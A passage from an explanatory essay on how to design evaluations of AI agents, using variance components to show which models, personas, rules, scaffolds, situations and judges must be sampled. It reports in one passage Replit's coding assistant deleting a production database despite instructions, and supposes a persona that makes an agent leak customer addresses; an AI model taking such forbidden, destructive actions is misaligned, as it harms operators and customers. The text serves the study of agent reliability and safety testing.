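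Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's examples for blurring the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. For instance, a crop variety may grow taller on average without anyone knowing which genes are responsible. Likewise, a large persona component doesn't show which sentence in SOUL.md changed an agent's behavior. To find out, an operator would still have to edit sentences and compare the results.

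### What each view can still claim

There is strong evidence that personas shape the traits and habits their text names. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave simulated students the high ADHD persona, self-reports averaged 30.2 with a standard deviation of only 1.8 across five models and three forms of the prompt. The evidence is much weaker for decisions that the text doesn't mention. Most of the large shares attributed to personas come from studies in which researchers deliberately wrote very different personas.

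Models differ even when nobody specifies the behavior, which is evidence for the model view. In *CoMPASS*, every Claude model differed reliably from every model by another company, and models from the same company tended to score alike whatever their size. This suggests that developers' training choices matter, but it doesn't show that the differences would persist under a persona that told the agent to discourage attachment.

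The best evidence for the situation view comes from what agents do during a task. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, the story around a task had a larger effect than personas, and in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the information available had a larger effect than models or budgets. Each paper compared only some of the layers, so neither ranks them all.

As for rules, the evidence supports an effect of their presence and content. No study yet provides a general estimate for their wording.

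### A study that could settle the dispute

No published study appears to vary models, personas, rule wordings and situations in one crossed design. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues come closest. They tested five models, three personas, three forms of the persona prompt and two settings, school and work, running each combination 50 times. Even without an ADHD persona, average self-reports differed between settings, at 18.2 for students and 13.9 for employees. But they did not vary rules, and they analyzed the two settings separately, so they did not estimate how the setting interacts with the other factors.

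A fuller study could use the refund agent, and it would need at least eight levels of each main facet. Simulations suggest that eight is about the minimum for stable estimates in simpler designs.

| Facet | Levels | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | Models that shops use, from several developers |
| Persona | 8 | Persona files from working shops, with any refund rules removed |
| Rule | 8 | Different refund policies, such as a deadline or a spending limit |
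| Wording | 3 for each rule | Paraphrases that lead people to the same decision in borderline cases |
| Situation | 8 | Ways of asking, such as anger, a story of hardship or a misleading photograph |

The request would have to break whichever rule is in force. For example, an angry customer would ask on day 34 if the rule is a 30-day deadline, and ask for $140 if it is a $100 limit. The researchers could then combine every situation with every rule. All agents would also have the same scaffold and opening instruction, unlike the agents on Moltbook.

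With two runs of each combination, the study would need 8 × 8 × 8 × 3 × 8 × 2 = 24,576 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues collected about 25 times as many. Two runs of each are enough to separate random variation from the most complex interactions, because the study would repeat more than 12,000 combinations.

Wordings are nested within rules, so the score for each run is:

X = μ + ν(m) + ν(p) + ν(s) + ν(r) + ν(w:r)
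 + ν(mp) + ν(ms) + ν(ps) + ν(mr) + ν(pr) + ν(sr)
 + ν(mw:r) + ν(pw:r) + ν(sw:r) + … + e

The dots stand for the nine interactions among three or more facets. In all, the researchers would estimate 23 components and the variance between runs. Messing uses the same kind of analysis, with a separate term for each random facet and interaction.

The researchers should record several outcomes from every run: whether the agent issued the refund, how long its reply was and how strict it said it was. If the persona accounts for most of the variation in how the agent describes itself but little of the variation in refunds, the difference must come from the choice of outcome, because the levels and the analysis are the same. They could also add two extreme personas and calculate the shares with and without them, to measure how much the choice of levels affects the shares. Publishing the average outcome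 for every combination of model, persona and rules would let other researchers apply a different statistic and see how behavior changes when an operator changes one layer.

The results for refunds would then distinguish the rival views.

| Pattern in the components | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Large persona effect, small interactions with model and situation | The persona view: the same text has a similar effect on most agents |
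| Large model effect, small interactions with persona and situation | The model view: some models are more lenient under almost any persona |
| Large situation effect, small interactions with model and persona | The situation view: the same requests win over most agents |
| Interactions larger than the main effects | None of the three: the effect of a layer depends mainly on the others |

A result from refund agents might not apply to agents that write code or moderate a forum. Researchers could test this by repeating the study with the same models and personas in a different job.

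## Which conditions an evaluation must sample

A test of one shop's refund agent needs to vary only the customers and their requests. A developer who wants to know whether model A follows policies in general must also vary the personas, rules and scaffolds, because operators will choose their own. A draft NIST guide recommends that evaluators define their objective before choosing benchmarks that meet it, according to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the draft.

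Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Many published scores measure one agent but are reported under the model's name, so readers may assume that they hold in every scaffold.

### Signal for one claim, error for another

Suppose a tester ranks many models by how often they refuse improper refund requests. Every model handles the same requests in the same *setting*, a combination of persona, rules and scaffold. The tester has estimated these variance components on the log-odds scale. The figures are invented.

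| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.5 |
| Model × setting | 0.3 |
| Model × task | 1.0 |
| Residual | 3.29 |

A task here is one refund request. The residual is the standard variance for yes/no outcomes and covers both differences between runs and the three-way interaction. The average effects of tasks and settings are left out because they don't affect a ranking.

After 50 tasks in one setting, the models' averages have a variance of 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.0/50 + 3.29/50 = 0.886. A shop that already uses this setting wants to know which model works best in it. A model's general strictness and its fit with the setting therefore both count as signal, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.8/0.886 = 0.90, high enough for the shop to rely on the ranking. The developer wants a ranking that also holds in other settings, so the fit with this one counts as error. The coefficient for the same scores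 is then only 0.5/0.886 = 0.56, too low for the developer to rely on the ranking.

### What more tasks can't fix

The developer could respond by testing more requests. The table compares this with testing in more settings, using the same invented components.

| Plan | Runs per model | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks in one setting | 50 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.020 + 0.066) | 0.56 |
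| 200 tasks in one setting | 200 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.005 + 0.016) | 0.61 |
| 50 tasks in each of four settings | 200 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.075 + 0.020 + 0.016) | 0.82 |
| 13 tasks in each of four settings | 52 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.075 + 0.077 + 0.063) | 0.70 |

Using four times as many tasks raises the coefficient by 0.05, while spreading the same number of runs over four settings raises it by 0.26. More tasks reduce only the error that comes from tasks, so with one setting the coefficient can never exceed 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. Even 52 runs in four settings give a higher coefficient than an unlimited number in one.

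Hardy and colleagues prove this in general for scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, every error term that involves tasks shrinks to zero, but the term for the interaction between model and scaffold stays at its variance divided by the number of scaffolds. The argument also applies to personas or rules, because the formula is the same whichever of these is varied. The argument assumes that the four settings are a fair sample of those the developer cares about.

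Unlike a ranking, a claim that a model "behaves well" usually means that it stays below some limit, so the average effect of each setting matters too. Suppose this effect has a variance of 0.4. For a model tested in one setting, the error from settings alone then has a variance of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If model A approves 5% of improper requests in that setting, an approximate 95% interval for its typical rate across settings runs from 1% to 21%, however many requests the tester sends. If 5% is instead its typical rate over four settings, the interval is 2% to 11%. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they analyzed.

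### What agent leaderboards can rank

Hardy and colleagues' dataset covers 22 benchmarks, but their estimates for individual benchmarks come from the nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison run by Princeton researchers. Together, these nine cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with two or three scaffolds on each benchmark. The same model with a different reasoning setting counts as a different model.

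Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were much more reliable than rankings of models in general (reliability coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99, against 0.15 to 0.84). An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for models by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, the coefficient would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. With more tasks, only two of the nine benchmarks could exceed 0.75.

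The researchers also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 for Online Mind2Web to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The lowest estimate has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58, because two scaffolds are weak evidence about scaffolds in general. The choice of scaffold can clearly change how models rank, but how often it does so on a particular benchmark is much less clear.

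Spreading the tasks over different benchmarks helps if the claim is about many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same number of tasks, the coefficient for ranking models would be 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. Running every task on HAL costs over $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a coefficient of about 0.71.

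However, adding benchmarks does not remove the error from using one scaffold. A simple calculation from the published standard deviations gives a ceiling of about 0.76 for nine benchmarks with one scaffold, and about 0.90 with four. These ceilings are rough because the estimate for the interaction between model and scaffold is imprecise.

Messing found a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on the command line. The leaderboard's margins of error reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and the interaction between model and scaffold, estimated from six scaffolds, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

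A good test can still have a low coefficient if the models being compared are nearly equal. Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the scores of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, spanned 19.2 percentage points in September 2024 and now span 3.6. No two of the current ten differ significantly. If ten agents all refuse nearly every improper request, their ranking will be unreliable, but a shop could safely choose any of them. For a claim about a limit, an evaluator should therefore report the score's margin of error instead of relying on the coefficient.

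### Averages that hide opposite effects

A facet can matter a lot even if its average effect is small. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the handling of safe and unsafe requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model use simple tools, one added a critic, and one, map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent them to the model in separate calls and combined the answers.

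In the October 2026 revision, which covers 60,112 scored answers, the benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variation and the scaffold for 0.5%. Despite the scaffold's small share, testing only one scaffold may not be enough, for two reasons.

First, these are shares of the variation among single yes/no answers. Most of that variation comes from differences between questions and other variation within each combination. Models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly and 68.6% of the time with map-reduce, while the other two scaffolds stayed within one percentage point of the direct rate. By a simple calculation, the differences among these four rates account for only about 0.4% of the variation in yes/no answers. A scaffold can therefore produce an extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions even when the share is below 1%.

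The other reason is that the scaffolds affected models in opposite ways. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change over all models was 0.4 points. An operator who switched to map-reduce because the average change was small could make an agent much more or much less sycophantic, depending on its model.

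The benchmark accounts for a large share of the variation because each benchmark defines a safe answer differently, and models gave far fewer safe answers on the sycophancy questions than on the others. This difference in difficulty doesn't change the ranking of models, unlike the interaction between model and benchmark, which accounts for 1.9% of the variation.

Part of the scaffold's effect seems to come from question format. Map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options before the separate calls, so most calls received an open question. In another experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points on three of the safety benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score with multiple-choice questions, and Opus 4.6 did with open ones. The two versions also used different scoring methods,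 which may explain some of the gap. Since customers don't send refund agents multiple-choice questions, a test for a shop should use ordinary messages.

Gringras projects that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the generalizability coefficient for ranking models from 0.251 to 0.51. The estimate of 0.251 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58, which confirms how little can be established from five models. Gringras concludes that deployment decisions shouldn't be based on one combined safety score, and that each configuration needs its own test. That is sound advice for someone deploying a particular agent, but the data don't rule out a dependable general score, because the interval extends to 0.879.

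### Error from the scorer

Some outcomes can be checked without judgment. For example, a payment record shows whether the agent issued a refund. Ratings of politeness or safety depend on the scorer, which is usually another language model.

In Messing's safety test, three judges scored 141 answers from four models. The judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance, their disagreement about particular answers for 17%, and their different reactions to the wording of their instructions for 12%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political content, margins of error calculated without such sources of variance were 53% to 70% too small.

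Collecting more data from the same judge makes this worse, because the margin of error narrows around that one judge's result. Messing simulated this with Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. When one judge with one prompt scored 2,000 comparisons, a supposed 95% interval contained the average across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

The choice of judge can also change which model ranks first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) compared labels from human experts and GPT-4o-mini on the same agents' work. Claude ranked first under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first under GPT-4o-mini's. Since GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o come from the same developer, an evaluator should probably avoid a judge related to one of the models under test.

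Automatic tests have this problem too. Dong and colleagues report that stricter tests on SWE-bench Verified rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's solutions that had been counted as correct, and that the correction reversed 8 of 18 neighboring positions in the ranking.

Adding a few judges is usually enough. Messing projects that, for the safety test, three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the margin of error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one version. Using five versions and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the cost. These reductions depend on which judges are chosen. Messing treats judges as a fixed facet because evaluators pick them deliberately, so an average over three judges applies only to that panel. Checking whether the panel is right requires comparing its judgments with human labels.

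### A sampling guide

An evaluator can now work out which facets to hold fixed and which to sample. The table covers three claims. The third would interest a company that writes one AGENTS.md for agents on many models.

| Facet | "Our refund agent follows our policy" | "Model A follows refund policies" | "These rules work on any model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version in use and every fallback | The named version, at each reasoning setting operators use | Sample models from several developers |
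| Persona | The shop's own | Sample | Sample |
| Rules and paraphrases | The shop's own text | Sample policies, and paraphrases of each | The exact text |
| Situations | Sample the shop's requests | Sample requests from many shops | Sample requests from many shops |
| Scaffold | The shop's own | Sample | Sample |
| Runs | Repeat important cases | Usually one per combination after a pilot | Usually one per combination after a pilot |
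| Judges | Several, if the outcome needs judgment | Several, if the outcome needs judgment | Several, if the outcome needs judgment |

**Model versions** matter even to a shop that never edits its configuration. The shop needs a separate result for each fallback model. Providers can also change how they run a model without changing its version name. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) recommends comparing results from different periods to detect this. A shop could rerun the same small set of requests every month.

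An evaluator who makes a claim about a model should test it with persona files from working agents, after removing any rules, rather than with personas written to contrast with each other.

An evaluation should sample paraphrases if its claim covers a policy that others will word for themselves, since sentences with the same meaning may produce different behavior. A shop only needs to test its own sentence about the 30-day limit, but a developer who says that model A respects 30-day limits should test several limits and at least two or three wordings of each.

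One faulty paraphrase can greatly inflate the measured effect of wording. Messing tested models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, with several versions of the instructions. Differences among four acceptable versions accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth version left out the instruction to reply with a letter, so many answers ran on until they were cut off. Including that version and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. An evaluator who finds a large effect of wording should read the transcripts before concluding that a model is sensitive to phrasing.

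**Situations** need the most variety, because every claim in the table generalizes to requests that nobody has tested. Two requests of the same type can have quite different results. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure computer networks, generated several instances from each task template. Differences between instances accounted for 33% to 86% of the variation in scores, depending on the agent, with a median of 57%. A tester should therefore write several messages for "angry customer after the deadline", with different products, dates and amounts. The ranking of the benchmark's eight agents was fairly stable across types of task, so comparing agents may require less variety than measuring how often each one fails.

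Task length matters too. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks, 94.9%, but came fourth on very long ones, with 66.7%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about equal on short tasks, but Llama was 20 percentage points ahead on very long ones. If customers often argue for thirty messages, a test with one message per customer could favor the wrong model.

Test environments are often tidier than real ones. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gave agents the same tasks in a full simulated company and in a smaller environment built around each task. Agents did better in the smaller environment on seven of eight tasks. They failed 175 checks in the full company and 63 in the smaller environment because they never reached the evidence. Similarly, a refund agent can find an order more easily in a database that contains only that order than in one that contains thousands.

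Varying the scaffold takes a lot of work, because someone has to install and maintain each one. An evaluator who can test only one should limit the claim to that scaffold. With two or three, the evaluator will get a poor estimate of the interaction between model and scaffold, but will see whether the ranking changes between scaffolds.

### How many of each

Choosing how many levels of each facet to sample requires estimates of the variance components, which have to come from a pilot study. A pilot needs more levels of a facet than a routine test does. Estimating how much settings matter takes about eight settings, whereas the earlier example reaches a coefficient of 0.82 with four once the components are known. A developer could run one large pilot and use its estimates to design several smaller evaluations.

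Using the components from someone else's study is risky. In Żatuchin's study of how consistently models recommend brands, five runs gave a coefficient of 0.96 for telling 250 different questions apart, but only 0.27 for telling apart five versions of one question. The difference came from how much the questions varied. Żatuchin, whose company sells a product based on the method, earlier published fixed numbers of runs for different purposes but withdrew them because they were based on synthetic data.

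Żatuchin proposes instead that the number of runs needed to reach a coefficient of 0.8 is four times the variance between runs divided by the variance between the things being compared. This gives four runs if the two variances are equal, and sixteen if the variance between the things being compared is a quarter of the variance between runs.

That rule applies when the only source of error is the difference between identical runs. When tasks vary too, running a new task usually reduces error more than repeating an old one, because a repeat reduces only the error from runs. On MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan of the same size that used more questions and prompts.

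Repeated runs are still necessary to learn whether an agent treats the same request the same way. Suppose one agent always approves half of a set of borderline requests and always refuses the rest, while another approves each request at random, half the time. Both approve 50%, and only repeated runs can tell them apart. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency with (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on one task. If p is instead the approval rate for one request, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. A shop would care about the difference, because customers with identical complaints may find out that they were treated differently.

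### Personas in use are not a random sample

Even personas taken from working agents are not a random sample, because nobody has a list of all the personas in use and operators keep writing new ones. Many also start from the same default file, so fifty personas may vary much less than fifty written independently.

Scaffolds raise the same difficulty. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that developers select scaffolds and often build them for a particular benchmark. They limit their claims to scaffolds like the ones in their data. It is reasonable to limit claims about personas in the same way, but a developer then can't be sure how an agent will behave when an operator gives it a persona unlike any in the test.

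Publishing the result for each persona reduces the problem, because readers can then apply their own mix. In the example from the start, model A approved 4 improper requests per hundred with a brisk persona and 30 with a warm one, while model B approved 10 and 14. If 10% of shops use the warm persona and the rest use the brisk one, model A averages 6.6 approvals and model B averages 10.4. If half of them use the warm persona, model A averages 17 and model B averages 12. Model A is stricter on average as long as fewer than about 27% of shops use the warm persona.

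Reaching that conclusion doesn't require a random sample. A marketplace that knows roughly how its shops write their personas can tell whether it is above or below 27%, and a single shop can look up the result for its own persona and ignore the average. With more personas, an evaluator could sort them into types, test several of each and weight the types by how common they are. The weights may be wrong, but anyone with better figures can replace them.

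This works for the types of persona that the evaluation includes. It can't help with a new type, and a margin of error calculated from the sampled personas won't reflect the risk that the agent behaves differently with one. An operator with an unusual persona has to test it directly.

### Rare and severe behavior

An average over many ordinary tasks can be highly reliable and still miss the behavior that matters most. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

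For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This score can still hide differences between agents, since an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% both score 0.99. Reporting frequency and severity separately, which their more detailed measures allow, avoids the problem.

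Sample size is the next difficulty. If an agent never does something in 300 independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without the behavior. Safety engineers in other fields set much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

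Even 30,000 runs won't reveal a behavior that depends on a condition the test leaves out. Suppose one persona in fifty makes an agent send customers' addresses to strangers in 10% of conversations, and no other persona ever does. The average rate across all personas is 0.2%. A tester who samples four personas has only an 8% chance of including one that leaks addresses. In the other 92% of cases, the test will find nothing, however many times the tester runs it. The tester would need to sample 149 personas to have a 95% chance of including at least one that leaks addresses.

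Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for such behavior. A tester can instead write personas and situations that are likely to cause it, then change them in ways that make it more common. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues did something similar when they modified their environments until agents misbehaved. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible and which conditions cause it, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. If the tester finds no failure, it may still occur under conditions they didn't try.

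An operator can also make the agent's worst behavior less harmful. If the payment tool rejects every refund above $100, a tester can check that limit without sampling personas. The agent might still approve many small refunds that it should refuse. A tester can measure how often this happens on average by sampling customers and requests.
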